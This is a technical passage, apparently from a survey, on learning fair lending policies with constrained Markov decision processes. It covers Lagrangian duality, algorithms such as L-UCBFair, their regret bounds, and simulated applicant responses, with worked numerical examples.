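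Every policy has visit frequencies that satisfy the flow constraints. For any fixed policy, those constraints have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so any x that satisfies them gives the visit frequencies of the policy the bank reads off from x. Solving the program therefore gives the best fair policy if there is one, and if the program has no solution, neither does the bank's problem.

The same approach works for V_g ≥ c. If the state is the whole population, as in the formulation of Yin and colleagues, V_g is a weighted sum of visit frequencies, so the constraint is linear, but there are far too many possible populations to list. If the state is one applicant, the bank can keep separate frequencies for each of the H rounds and add a variable d_t for each round that is at least as large as the gap in acceptance rates in either direction. The constraint is then d₁ + … + d_H ≤ H − c,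 which is also linear. This would not work for equal opportunity among people who are qualified in the current round, because their number depends on the policy.

### When the best fair policy is random

Without a fairness constraint, a problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that takes one definite action in each state. Wen and colleagues use a small example to show that a fairness constraint changes this. Let γ = 1/2. Majority applicants receive a reward of 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, whatever the bank does. Minority applicants also receive 0 in the first round, but in every later round they receive 2 if the bank takes one action and 0 if it takes the other.

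The later rounds carry half the total weight, so U_maj = 1/2. If the bank takes the generous action with probability q, then U_min = q. The constraint is |q − 1/2| ≤ ε, which excludes both q = 0 and q = 1 whenever ε is below 1/2, so only random policies are fair. If the bank earns more from the generous action, its best choice is q = 1/2 + ε.

Changing the minority's reward of 2 to 0 leaves no fair policy for ε below 1/2, because the majority's total is still 1/2 and the minority's is 0 under every policy.

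In the loan model, the program always has a solution, because the applicant's reward depends only on the bank's action. A bank that ignores the state and offers every applicant a loan with the same probability gives both groups the same total reward, though it may earn little. If u instead measured something about the applicants' circumstances, such as their credit scores, a solution would no longer be guaranteed.

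### Putting a price on unfairness

The bank can also return to the Bellman equation by replacing the constraint with a price. The Lagrangian of the cumulative problem is

L(π, ν) = V_r(π) + ν (V_g(π) − c), with ν ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier ν is the penalty for each unit by which the policy falls short of the threshold. For a fixed ν, the policy that maximises L is the one with the highest total of r + νg. Finding that policy is an ordinary unconstrained problem with a single reward, which the bank can solve state by state. The remaining step is to find the right value of ν.

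Suppose the bank has two policies and the threshold is c = 8.

| Policy | Return V_r | Fairness score V_g | Value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 − 2ν |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7 + ν |

Policy A earns more than policy B but misses the fairness threshold of 8. If the bank draws a policy at random before each episode and picks B with probability w, its expected return is 10 − 3w and its expected fairness score is 6 + 3w. The bank needs w ≥ 2/3 to meet the threshold, so the best mixture uses B two thirds of the time and has an expected return of 8.

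The price leads to the same number. Any policy that meets the threshold has L at least as large as its return, so for every ν the highest value of L is an upper bound on what a fair policy can earn. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds:

min over ν ≥ 0 of max(10 − 2ν, 7 + ν)

The bound is 10 at ν = 0 and 9 at ν = 2. It is lowest, at 8, where the two lines cross at ν = 1. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return falls as the fairness threshold rises, so raising the threshold from 8 to 8.5 lowers the best return from 8 to 7.5.

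At ν = 1, both policies have L = 8, so maximising the combined reward does not determine how the bank should mix them. An algorithm that keeps adjusting ν may alternate between A and B instead. The mixture also meets the threshold only on average, since a third of the episodes use A and have an expected score of 6.

If the bank had to commit to A or B, it would have to choose B and earn 7, while the dual value would still be 8. The difference of 1 is a duality gap, which randomising removes. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its fairness score and its return. Mixing two policies reaches every point on the line segment between them, so the points for all randomised policies form a convex set. A straight line touches the edge of this set at the best point that meets the threshold, and the line's slope gives the multiplier. In the example, the line is V_r + V_g = 16, and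 no mixture lies above it. This argument holds only if the bank can use every randomised policy. If it considers only the policies that a particular neural network can represent, the set may not be convex and a gap may remain.

### Strict feasibility and the size of the multiplier

Slater's condition, or strict feasibility, limits how large the multiplier can be. Let π₀ be a policy that exceeds the threshold by a margin ξ > 0, V* the best return under the constraint and ν* an optimal multiplier. Since there is no duality gap, V* is the highest value of L at ν*, so it is at least as large as the value for π₀:

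V* ≥ V_r(π₀) + ν* (V_g(π₀) − c) ≥ V_r(π₀) + ν*ξ

Rearranging gives

ν* ≤ (V* − V_r(π₀)) / ξ

In the example, B exceeds the threshold by 1, so the upper bound on ν* is (8 − 7)/1 = 1, which equals ν*. If the reward in each round is between 0 and 1, V* is at most H, and the bound is at most H/ξ. A learning algorithm that adjusts ν can therefore cap it at H/ξ without knowing V*.

If the threshold were 9, B would meet it exactly. The dual would minimize max(10 − 3ν, 7), which equals 7 for every ν ≥ 1. There would still be no duality gap, but optimal multipliers could be arbitrarily large. If the threshold were 9.5, no policy would meet it, and both lines, 10 − 3.5ν and 7 − 0.5ν, would decrease without bound as ν increased.

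In the loan model, a bank that lends to everyone with the same probability has a gap of zero, so Slater's condition holds for any ε above 0. If the minority receives too few offers, the multiplier ν adds a bonus of ν/p_min for each loan to a minority applicant and a charge of ν/p_maj for each loan to a majority applicant. If the minority share is 29 per cent, these are 3.4ν and 1.4ν. With these amounts fixed, the bank can solve each group's problem separately.

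### Too many states for a linear program

The linear program needs a finite list of states, but α and β can grow without end. The list also becomes very long if the bank decides on several applicants together: with 100 possible states per applicant, a batch of five has 10 billion combinations. For such cases, Wen and colleagues adapt the constrained cross-entropy method, which searches through policies by trial and error in a simulator. A set of numerical parameters describes each policy, and the search goes as follows:

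1. Draw a batch of policies from a normal distribution over the parameters.
2. Simulate each policy many times to estimate the bank's return and the gap between the groups.
3. If enough policies have a gap within the tolerance, less a safety margin, keep those with the highest returns. Otherwise, keep those with the smallest gaps.
4. Move the distribution towards the policies kept, with more weight on higher returns, and start again.

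After a set number of repetitions, the method draws one policy and returns it only if its estimated gap passes a final check. The method may miss the best policy because the search can settle on one that is better only than similar policies.

Wen and colleagues prove that any policy the method returns is fair with high probability if the simulations are numerous and long enough. The number of simulations needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε requires four times as many simulations. Their condition on length mistakenly omits a division by log(1/γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and a safety margin of 10 per cent, the condition allows simulations of 13 rounds, which leave out 88 per cent of the discounted weight. With the division restored, it requires about 1,300 rounds.

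### A simulation with American credit scores

Wen and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a simulation fitted partly to American credit scores. White applicants were the majority group, and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together were the minority group. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.1 and compared their method with three alternatives. The first was a race-blind bank that maximised its reward without a fairness constraint. The second bank imposed fairness as though its decisions never changed the applicants. The third, a conservative bank, required fairness no matter how the applicants might change, which forced it to offer everyone a loan with the same probability.

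| Policy | Bank's reward, demographic parity | Disparity | Bank's reward, equal opportunity | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Ignoring dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Disparity here is the gap between the groups' totals. Ignoring the dynamics caused disparity to exceed the limit, though only slightly for equal opportunity. Under demographic parity, the violations were proportionally larger at stricter limits. The disparity was 0.079 when the limit was 0.05, and 0.052 when the limit was 0.025.

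The rewards probably include an added constant of 10, which makes fairness appear to cost the bank almost nothing. At the published interest rate of 17.3 per cent, the bank breaks even on people who repay with probability 0.85. The fitted averages are 0.76 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, although Wen and colleagues describe the average applicant as profitable. A bank that ignored credit records would therefore lose money by lending, so the best conservative policy would be to refuse everyone and earn nothing. Fifty rounds of repaid loans would earn at most 8.7, less than any reward in the table. Adding a constant would keep the rewards positive, which the cross-entropy method requires because it uses them as weights. If the constant is 10, demographic parity reduced the bank's actual profit from 0.43 to 0.40 (about 7 per cent), and the conservative bank made no loans.

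The linear program gave similar results on a simplified version with finitely many states. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constraint reduced the disparity from 0.26 to 0.01 and the bank's reward from 0.69 to 0.68.

These figures depend on responses that nobody measured. Wen and colleagues set the effect of a refusal and the degree of risk aversion by hand. They also chose to start the simulation with ten past loans for each majority applicant and seven for each minority applicant. Their data had no record of how people's scores changed over time.

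### Learning the transition model first

Wen and colleagues also consider a bank that does not know the transition model. The bank will see N applicants, each treated as an episode of H rounds, and uses a strategy called explore-then-commit. For the first N₀ applicants, it lends or refuses at random with equal probability in every round. This policy is fair because both groups receive offers at the same rate, and it eventually produces data on every reachable state. The bank then estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions, solves for the best policy in the estimated model, and uses that policy for the remaining applicants.

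To allow for estimation errors, the bank limits the gap in the estimated model to ε/2. If N₀ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap is at most ε and every episode uses a fair policy, including episodes in the exploration phase. Wen and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that meets the stricter limit of ε/4.

The total regret grows as N^(2/3), the same rate as for the algorithm of Deng and colleagues. To reduce the loss per applicant to e, the bank needs a number of exploratory episodes proportional to 1/e². It then loses up to e on each later applicant, so the total is roughly 1/e² + Ne. Choosing e = N^(−1/3) makes both terms equal to N^(2/3). The exploration needed to enforce the fairness limit adds a term proportional to 1/ε².

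The constants in the formula for N₀ are too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. With ten states, ten rounds, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 46 trillion applicants. In their simulation, Wen and colleagues explored for 100 episodes out of 1,000 and met the fairness constraint in every episode of all five runs. They needed so few because they estimated the parameters of the beta distributions instead of every transition probability. Even so, the first 100 applicants received loans at random, and a real bank would be reluctant to lend that way.

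### A fair long-run distribution

Discounting gives the most weight to the early rounds. Rateike and colleagues aim instead for fairness in the state the population eventually settles into. They look for a fixed policy under which each group's distribution of credit scores converges to a stationary distribution, which stays the same from round to round. In the flow constraints above, this corresponds to setting γ = 1, which removes the starting distribution b.

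For the policy to work from any starting point, each group's scores must converge to a single stationary distribution. This happens if people can eventually move from any score to any other and the movements do not follow a fixed cycle. With n score levels, Rateike and colleagues require a positive probability of moving between any two levels in exactly n rounds, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. They then maximise the bank's long-run profit subject to this condition and a limit on the long-run gap.

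A one-off subsidy that raises people's scores cannot change the long-run state of such a system, although it can make the system fairer before it reaches that state. A lasting change to the lending policy, to repayment rates or to how scores respond can change the long-run state. The 2023 preprint by Rateike and colleagues left interventions on the transition probabilities to future work, while the 2024 version treats subsidies and other interventions as a way to pursue short-term and long-term fairness together.

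In simulations with four levels of American credit scores and assumed applicant responses, the long-run policy reached an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.01 from many starting distributions. A policy retrained each round to be fair immediately also reached a small gap, but it did so by lending to everyone. The long-run policy earned only slightly less than an unfair policy that maximised profit, although it was not always fair before it reached the small gap.

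Rateike and colleagues also tested the case where the bank must estimate the transition model. They used 5,278 records from an American dataset on reoffending, simulated how people would respond to decisions and set a target of 0.01 for the long-run gap. The table gives averages over five runs with an estimated model. The total fairness score is 200 minus the total gap.

| Source of the transition model | Long-run gap | Total gap over 200 rounds | Total fairness score | Total profit |
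|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.009 | 3.3 | 196.7 | 9.81 |
| Historical data | 0.070 | 13.0 | 187.0 | 9.76 |
| Learned from scratch during use | 0.080 | 15.4 | 184.6 | 8.35 |
| Historical data, then updated during use | 0.010 | 5.1 | 194.9 | 9.35 |

With historical data alone, profit was almost as high as with the true model, but the long-run gap was seven times the target. A bank that monitored only its profit would not have noticed the error. With c = 190, the true model and the updated one would satisfy a cumulative constraint on average, and the other two would violate it. Even with the true model, nearly half of the total gap arose because the population had not yet settled, and a constraint on the long-run distribution does not count that part.

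## A population whose responses are unknown: the L-UCBFair algorithm

With L-UCBFair, a 2023 algorithm by Yin and colleagues, the bank learns from its own lending how much reward and fairness each classifier leads to over the rest of an episode. It does this without estimating a transition model, and it revises its policy before every new episode.

The explore-then-commit strategy in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* requires a finite set of states and actions. L-UCBFair allows both to be continuous, which is necessary because population distributions and credit-score cut-offs vary continuously.

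### What the bank still has to assume

The bank does not know how the population responds, but it must assume a good deal about the form of the response.

L-UCBFair assumes that the population responds the same way in every episode. Applicants may react differently in year three of an episode than in year one, because the algorithm estimates each step separately. But if a recession changes how borrowers behave from one episode to the next, the bank averages old and new data, and its estimates fit neither period. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) allows rewards and transitions to drift, as long as the total drift stays within a limit.

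The population's response must also depend only on the current distribution and the classifier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that history and outside conditions may matter too. For example, two populations might have the same scores and repayment rates while one carries far more debt. The bank would treat them as the same state and expect the same reaction from both.

The bank must observe the full distribution of applicants, including which rejected applicants would have repaid. Yin and colleagues note that a bank would have to estimate this distribution from a sample, with errors that vanish as the sample grows. This holds for random samples, but the bank sees repayment only for accepted borrowers, who are not a random sample of applicants.

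The most demanding assumption is linearity. Someone must supply a feature map φ, which turns each pair of state and classifier into d numbers, and the transition probabilities must have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

The reward and the fairness score must also be linear in φ. The bank knows φ for every classifier in every state, but it has to learn μ. In the simplest case, the φs are weights that add up to 1, and each μ is a probability distribution over next year's population. With d = 3, the three distributions might describe a prosperous, an average and a struggling population, and one pair of cut-offs might give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

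Linearity makes learning manageable. Let Q_g(s, a) be the expected total fairness score from the current step to the end of the episode, if the bank uses classifier a now and follows its policy afterwards. Under the linear assumption,

Q_g(s, a) = g(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_g(s′) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

for some weights w, because the sum over next states affects only the μs. The same holds for Q_r, the expected total reward. The bank therefore estimates d weights per step for each, however many populations are possible.

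But linearity fits large populations poorly. When millions of people respond, individual randomness averages out, so the next distribution is almost deterministic. If it were fully deterministic, a linear model with d features would allow at most d next populations, since every transition must combine the same d distributions. Yin and colleagues point out that the assumption is well justified if φ can have infinitely many features. But their guarantee gets worse as d grows, and in their experiments they estimate a finite φ with a neural network. If the true response is not linear in φ, the estimates have a bias that more data cannot remove, and the lost reward and the unfairness can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

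The features φ must also change smoothly with the classifier, meaning that moving the cut-offs by a small distance may change φ by at most ρ times that distance. This condition fails if, say, a tenth of all applicants have a score of exactly 620. Moving a cut-off from 620 to 621 then rejects all of them at once, so the bank cannot use its experience with one cut-off to judge the other.

Finally, some policy must exceed the threshold c by a margin ξ (which Yin and colleagues write as γ), and the bank must know a value for ξ, which it uses to cap the Lagrange multiplier at ν_max = 2H/ξ. If the bank overestimates ξ, the cap may be too low, and the multiplier can reach the cap while the policy still misses the threshold. If ξ is close to zero, the cap is very high and the guarantee becomes weak. For demographic parity, the bank can calculate a margin without knowing how people respond. Accepting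 everyone gives zero disparity in every round, so V_g = H and the margin is H − c. The bank cannot calculate the margin this way for qualification-rate parity, because it depends on the unknown transitions.

### From lending records to a policy

L-UCBFair extends LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for problems without constraints. The first part of the name stands for least-squares value iteration and the second for upper confidence bound. Before each episode, the bank works backwards from the last step to the first. At step h, it fits the weights for fairness by minimising

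Σ [ g_h + V_g,h+1(s_h+1) − w·φ(s_h, a_h) ]² + ‖w‖², summed over past episodes

The first term in the brackets is the fairness score the bank observed at step h, and the second is its current estimate of the total fairness score over the remaining steps, starting from the population that followed. The term ‖w‖² keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there is little data. The bank fits a second regression for reward in the same way.

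The bank then adds a bonus to both estimates for classifiers it has little experience with:

β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ, summed over past episodes

If the features are yes-or-no indicators for different types of state and classifier, the bonus for a type that the bank has observed n times is β/√(n + 1). It falls to half its initial size after three observations and to a tenth after 99. The algorithm caps every estimate at H, the highest possible total. The bonus makes untried classifiers look both profitable and fair, so the bank tries them and learns whether they are.

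A bank cannot calculate estimates for infinitely many cut-offs. L-UCBFair therefore divides the set of possible actions into M regions, each consisting of the points nearest to one representative. The bank calculates Q_r and Q_g for the representatives only, picks a region, and draws its cut-offs uniformly at random from that region. The probability of each region follows a softmax rule:

probability of region i ∝ exp( α [ Q_r(s, i) + ν Q_g(s, i) ] )

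A large α makes the bank choose the best-looking region almost every time, while a small α spreads its choices. The algorithm for unconstrained problems always takes the best action. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, showed why this is a problem when there is a constraint. In the previous case, policy A had a return of 10 and a fairness score of 6, and policy B had 7 and 9. A has the higher combined value at ν = 0.999, and B has the higher one at ν = 1.001. This tiny change in ν moves the estimated fairness score from 6 to 9, although the best combined value hardly changes. The proof must control the estimation error for every value function the algorithm might produce, and such jumps make the set of these functions too large. Under the softmax rule, small changes in the estimates or in ν cause only small changes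 in the probabilities.

After the episode, the bank updates the multiplier:

ν ← ν + η (c − V_g), kept between 0 and ν_max

Here V_g is the bank's estimate for the policy it has just used, including the bonus, not the fairness score it measured during the episode. The penalty for unfairness rises in the next episode if this estimate is below the threshold and falls if it is above.

### One update with numbers

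Let H = 10 and c = 8, and let the number of planned episodes be K = 10,000. Under demographic parity the margin is 2, so ν_max = 10. The step size in the theorem is η = ν_max/(H√K) = 0.01. Suppose ν is now 1.5 and, to keep the arithmetic short, there are only two regions and α = 5. The bank has often used cut-offs from region 1 but seldom from region 2. Its estimates at the first step are as follows.

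| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the regression | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Fairness from the regression | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Bonus | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q_r | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Q_g | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Q_r + 1.5 Q_g | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| Probability | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Without the bonuses, region 1 would lead 17.6 to 16.95. The bonuses reverse the order, so the bank is more likely to try region 2.

The estimated fairness score of this policy is 0.38 × 7.4 + 0.62 × 8.0 ≈ 7.77, which is 0.23 below the threshold. The multiplier therefore rises by 0.01 × 0.23, from 1.5 to about 1.502. At this rate, the multiplier would take about 440 episodes to rise by 1. Without the bonuses, the estimated shortfall would have been 0.61, so optimism also slows the bank's reaction to unfairness.

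The settings in the theorem make this effect much larger. With ten indicator features and a 0.05 probability that the guarantee fails, the formula for β gives about 465 if its unspecified constant is 1. The estimated fairness score cannot fall below 8 until the bonus does, which takes more than 3,300 observations of the same type. The bank reaches the first step only once per episode, so ν stays at zero for at least the first 3,300 of the 10,000 episodes. For the first 2,100 or so, every estimate of reward is also at its ceiling of 10, and the bank chooses its cut-offs at random. The bank can use a smaller bonus, but then the theorem no longer applies.

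The number of regions is a worse problem. The theorem requires every cut-off pair to lie within 1/(2ρ(1 + ν_max)KH√d) of its representative. With ρ = 1 and the other numbers as before, that distance is about 0.00000014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering all pairs of cut-offs takes about 24 trillion regions. This barely weakens the guarantee, which depends on M only through the logarithm of a logarithm. But the bank must calculate two estimates for every region, so no bank could run the algorithm with these settings.

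### Regret and distortion

Yin and colleagues use two totals to measure performance during learning. Let π_k be the policy in episode k, s_k the population at the start of that episode, and π* the best policy that meets the constraint.

Regret(K) = Σ [ V_r(π*, s_k) − V_r(π_k, s_k) ], summed over K episodes

Distortion(K) = max( 0, Σ [ c − V_g(π_k, s_k) ] ), summed over K episodes

Regret is the return lost relative to π*. It can be negative, because a policy that ignores the constraint may earn more than the best fair one. In the example with A and B, the best fair return is 8, so a bank that always uses A has a regret of −2 per episode. Low regret is therefore a good result only if distortion, the total shortfall below the threshold, is also low. Fairer episodes can offset less fair ones in this total.

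Neither total counts lasting damage in full if the same population goes through all the episodes. Suppose the bank's lending in the first ten years ruins the credit records of group 2. In the next ten years, the bank's return is compared with what π* would earn from that starting point, not from the population that π* would have produced. With horizon H, the algorithm also plans at most H steps ahead. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* avoids restarts, as described below.

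The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, both regret and distortion are at most of order

H² √(d³K)

ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ξ. The bound on regret also contains a term of about 2H²√K/ξ, so a small margin makes it worse.

Because the totals grow no faster than √K, the averages per episode shrink at least as fast as 1/√K. Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes four times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many under the K^(2/3) rate of Deng and colleagues. The bound does not guarantee that any particular episode is fair or that the policy converges.

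The guarantee also takes a very long time to become useful. With H = d = 10, and with constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, the distortion bound is about 3,162√K. A bank with the maximum disparity in every round would have a distortion of 8K, which is below the bound until K reaches about 156,000 episodes. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.1 per episode takes a billion episodes. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the theorem gives a real lender no assurance within any realistic period. In 2024, Gohar and colleagues similarly objected that reinforcement learning for fairness in general is data-intensive and often unsuitable for real-world use.

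### Why the totals grow with √K

The proof closely follows that of Ghosh and colleagues. For any fixed price ν between 0 and ν_max, it shows that

Regret(K) + ν Σ [ c − V_g(π_k) ] ≤ T₁ + T₂ + T₃

T₁ measures how far the true combined value of π* exceeds the bank's optimistic estimate for its own policy, at each episode's multiplier. If the bank always took the action with the highest estimated value, the bonuses would make this difference zero or negative. But the softmax rule sometimes picks a worse action, and treating a whole region like its representative adds further error. When α grows in proportion to K, the softmax rule adds an amount that does not grow with K. When the regions are as small as the theorem requires, the error from using representatives adds at most about H√K.

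T₂ is the difference between the bank's estimates and the true values of the policies it used. It is roughly the sum of all the bonuses, and it determines the order of the bound. With indicator features, the bonuses for one type shrink like β, β/√2, β/√3 and so on, and the first n of them add up to about 2β√n. Spreading K observations over d types gives a total of order β√(dK) for each step. There are H steps, and β is of order dH, so the result is

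dH × H × √(dK) = H² √(d³K)

T₃ is the cost of adjusting the multiplier gradually:

T₃ = ν²/(2η) + ηH²K/2

The first part is large when the steps are small, because the multiplier takes too long to reach the right value, and the second is large when the steps are large, because the multiplier overshoots. A step size of ν_max/(H√K) balances the two, so that T₃ is at most ν_max H√K.

Setting ν = 0 gives the bound on regret. For distortion, the proof sets ν = ν_max, but it cannot simply divide by ν_max, because negative regret may offset a shortfall. If ν_max were exactly 1 in the example, always using A would give a combined total of −2 + 1 × 2 = 0 per episode, even though the bank missed its threshold by 2 every time. With ν_max = 2, the total is −2 + 2 × 2 = 2, so the negative regret no longer cancels the shortfall.

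In general, a policy that falls short by x can earn at most ν*x more than the best fair policy, where ν* is the optimal multiplier. If the average of regret plus ν_max times the shortfall is at most δ, then

x ≤ δ/(ν_max − ν*) ≤ 2δ/ν_max, provided that ν_max ≥ 2ν*

Since ν* can be as high as H/ξ, the proof requires a cap of 2H/ξ. Yin and colleagues set the cap to H/ξ where they state the assumption but use 2H/ξ in the last step of the proof. The mistake will often be harmless, because H/ξ is usually well above ν*, but only 2H/ξ is safe in every case. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) had already used the larger cap for this reason.

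### Fairness from the first episode

No learning method can guarantee V_g ≥ c from the first episode if it starts without any information about the constraint. Suppose the bank knows only that one of A and B has a fairness score of 6 and the other has 9. To reach 8, it must use the one with the higher score with probability at least 2/3. No policy can do this for both A and B, and the bank has to choose its first policy before it has any data on which one scores higher.

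A bank that already knows one strictly fair policy can, with high probability, meet the constraint in every episode, while regret still grows as √K. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that does this for linear models in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. The algorithm estimates reward optimistically but subtracts the bonus from its estimate of fairness, so a policy counts as fair only if this pessimistic estimate meets the constraint. The bank searches for the smallest multiplier whose policy passes this test. If even the largest multiplier fails, the bank uses the policy it already knows to be fair.

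Accepting everyone is such a policy for demographic parity. The number of episodes in which the bank must use it grows only logarithmically with K, but the bound on this number also contains the factor d³H⁴/ξ², which is 2.5 million for H = d = 10 and a margin ξ of 2. The regret bound is of order H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ, which with these values is about 500 times the bound for L-UCBFair. The method also needs a finite set of actions. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise assumes that the learner knows a strictly feasible policy.

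*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound that also grows as √K for linear models with a hard constraint at every step. Such a constraint is closer to a stepwise fairness rule. Kitamura and colleagues consider constraints of this kind too conservative for some tasks. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it does not drain its battery.

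If the bank only cares about the total shortfall over all episodes, it can aim slightly above c. Ghosh and colleagues show that this reduces the shortfall to zero once K is large enough, while regret stays of order √K. Early episodes can still be unfair, because later surpluses offset their shortfalls.

### What L-UCBFair adds to earlier methods

Ding and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues had proved bounds that grow as √K for finite sets of actions. L-UCBFair is essentially the 2022 algorithm with regions in place of single actions. Yin and colleagues describe their bounds as asymptotically the same as both earlier ones. All three grow as √K, but the bound of Ding and colleagues is of order dH³√K, while the other two are of order H²√(d³K). The bound of Ding and colleagues is about three times as large when H = d = 10, but smaller when there are many features and episodes are short.

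The earlier methods also differ in the kind of linear model they use. Ding and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are a fixed blend of known models in unknown proportions. A bank might have ten economists' predictions of how borrowers will react, and learn how much weight to give each. This assumption suits population-level responses better in one respect, because each candidate model can predict a different next population for every classifier, which removes the limit of d possible next populations. But the bank has to supply the candidate models, calculate averages over all possible next states and store its past policies. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) also assumes such a blend. It lets rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode but treats the constraint function as known. This is a minor requirement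 for group fairness, because a bank that observes the population can calculate the disparity of any classifier.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 remove the need for a margin. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) achieves √K growth for both regret and violations when the constraints are random, even if no policy exceeds the threshold. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) does the same for linear models with a computationally efficient algorithm, even when the loss and the constraint change arbitrarily between episodes, provided that the learner sees both functions in full after each episode. A bank using such a method would not have to guess ξ, which is especially helpful for qualification-rate parity.

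*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) replaces episodes with one unending run and evaluates the policy by its long-run average reward. This is closer to a bank's situation, since a bank cannot return a population to its starting point. The features must still be known, and the algorithm still relies on a margin to bound the multiplier.

The feature map has proved harder to do without. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) assumes that a suitable φ exists within a known class of candidates and learns which one to use. Its bound on regret and violation grows as K^(3/4), so halving the bound's per-round average takes 16 times as many rounds. The best possible rate is still unknown. Each round uses 2H + 1 runs of the process, or 21 for H = 10, but the bound excludes rewards and violations in the auxiliary runs, which in lending would also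 affect real applicants. The bound also grows with the number of actions to the power 3/2, which rules out fine divisions of a continuous action space.

### Restless bandits

A related problem is how to divide a scarce resource among individuals whose responses are unknown. In a restless bandit, each "arm" might be a patient whose health changes whether or not a nurse calls, with different transition probabilities in the two cases. The nurse can call at most B patients in each period. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2023) adds the condition that patient n must receive calls in at least a fraction η_n of periods in the long run. With 100 patients, ten calls a week and η_n = 0.05, each patient gets a call at least once every 20 weeks on average. Meeting this condition takes five of the ten weekly calls, and the other five can go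 to the patients who would benefit most.

Treating all the patients together as one state would be hopeless, since 100 patients with two health states each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues, Fair-UCRL, keeps a separate transition model for each patient. At the start of each episode it proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates each patient's transition probabilities from past counts and forms a range of plausible values around them.
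2. It solves a linear program over occupancy measures, using the most favourable values in that range. The limit of B calls only has to hold on average at this stage.
3. From the solution, it works out how often the plan calls each patient in each state, and uses that frequency as the patient's priority.
4. In every period, the nurse calls the B patients with the highest priority, so the limit holds each time.

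Both the lost reward and each patient's shortfall in calls grow as √T over T periods, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lost reward is measured against an index policy that is only asymptotically optimal, because finding the true optimum is intractable. The bound on the shortfall is also larger when a patient's health takes longer to settle into its long-run pattern.

The constraint has the same cumulative form as V_g ≥ c, but it guarantees each individual a minimum rather than limiting a gap between groups. It can be met even if some patients get only the minimum number of calls while others get one every week. It counts calls but does not measure whether they help. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021), an earlier study of fairness in restless bandits, assumes that an intervention always improves a person's chance of being in the good state next. That assumption may be reasonable for a nurse's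 call, but not for every loan.

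## What the learned policies did in simulated populations

In 2023, Yin and colleagues also tested L-UCBFair and a second learning agent, which has no guarantee, on simulated populations. They wanted to know whether the agents would give up reward in early rounds to bring the population into a better state. The agents did so in several simulations, but this result depends heavily on how the simulated people respond and what the reward measures.

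### How simulated applicants respond

People in these simulations copy each other. Members of a group see how well its qualified and unqualified members are doing, and whichever strategy pays better spreads. This process is called replicator dynamics, and the version used here comes from Raab and Liu, in *Unintended Selection* (2021). If q is a group's qualification rate, W₁ the average payoff to its qualified members and W₀ the average payoff to the others, then the next rate is

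q[t + 1] = q[t] W₁ / ( q[t] W₁ + (1 − q[t]) W₀ )

The payoffs depend on the bank's decisions. Raab and Liu used these values in one simulation:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified | 5.5 | 0.1 |

Everyone prefers a loan to a refusal, but an unqualified person with a loan does best because they avoided the cost of becoming qualified. Yin and colleagues describe the same ordering of payoffs but give no numbers.

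Suppose half of a group is qualified, and the bank accepts 50 per cent of the qualified members and 2.3 per cent of the others. Then W₁ = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and W₀ = 0.023 × 5.5 + 0.977 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22. The qualification rate rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If the bank accepts everyone, W₁ is 1 and W₀ is 5.5, and the rate falls to 0.15. If it refuses everyone, the rate rises to 0.83.

Generous lending therefore makes people less qualified in this model, much like the "lack of motivation" effect that Zhang and colleagues considered. If loans instead helped people to qualify, a very different policy would do best.

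Both groups follow the same rule, so any gap in qualification rates comes from unequal starting points and from the bank's decisions. People copy only members of their own group, which Raab and Liu call their most tenuous assumption. They suspect that even weak exchange between groups would eventually close the gap in their basic model, where the bank uses one cut-off for everybody.

### Synthetic scores and the Adult data

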